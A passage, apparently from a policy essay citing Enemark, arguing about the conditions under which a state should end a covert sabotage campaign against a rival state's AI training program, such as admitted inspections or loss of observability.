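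The condition for stopping is harder to write. Enemark asks only that a government be able to conceive of an end and want one, and almost any official could claim to meet that standard. "Until B is contained" is no better, as the long doubt over Iraq suggests. A needs conditions that someone outside the program could check. It might stop if B admits inspectors, if new evidence shows that the system is less dangerous than A feared, or if the next operation would do too little good to justify its risk. It should also stop if B moves the project somewhere A can't observe, because A could no longer tell whether its attacks were helping.

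If A wants sabotage to end with inspections, it has to tell B so, because B can't meet a demand it hasn't heard. Even if A admits to nothing, B will probably guess who has been wrecking its training runs. If A considers that too dangerous, it can't rely on anything B does to end the campaign, and will have to stop at a date or a number of operations that it set for itself.
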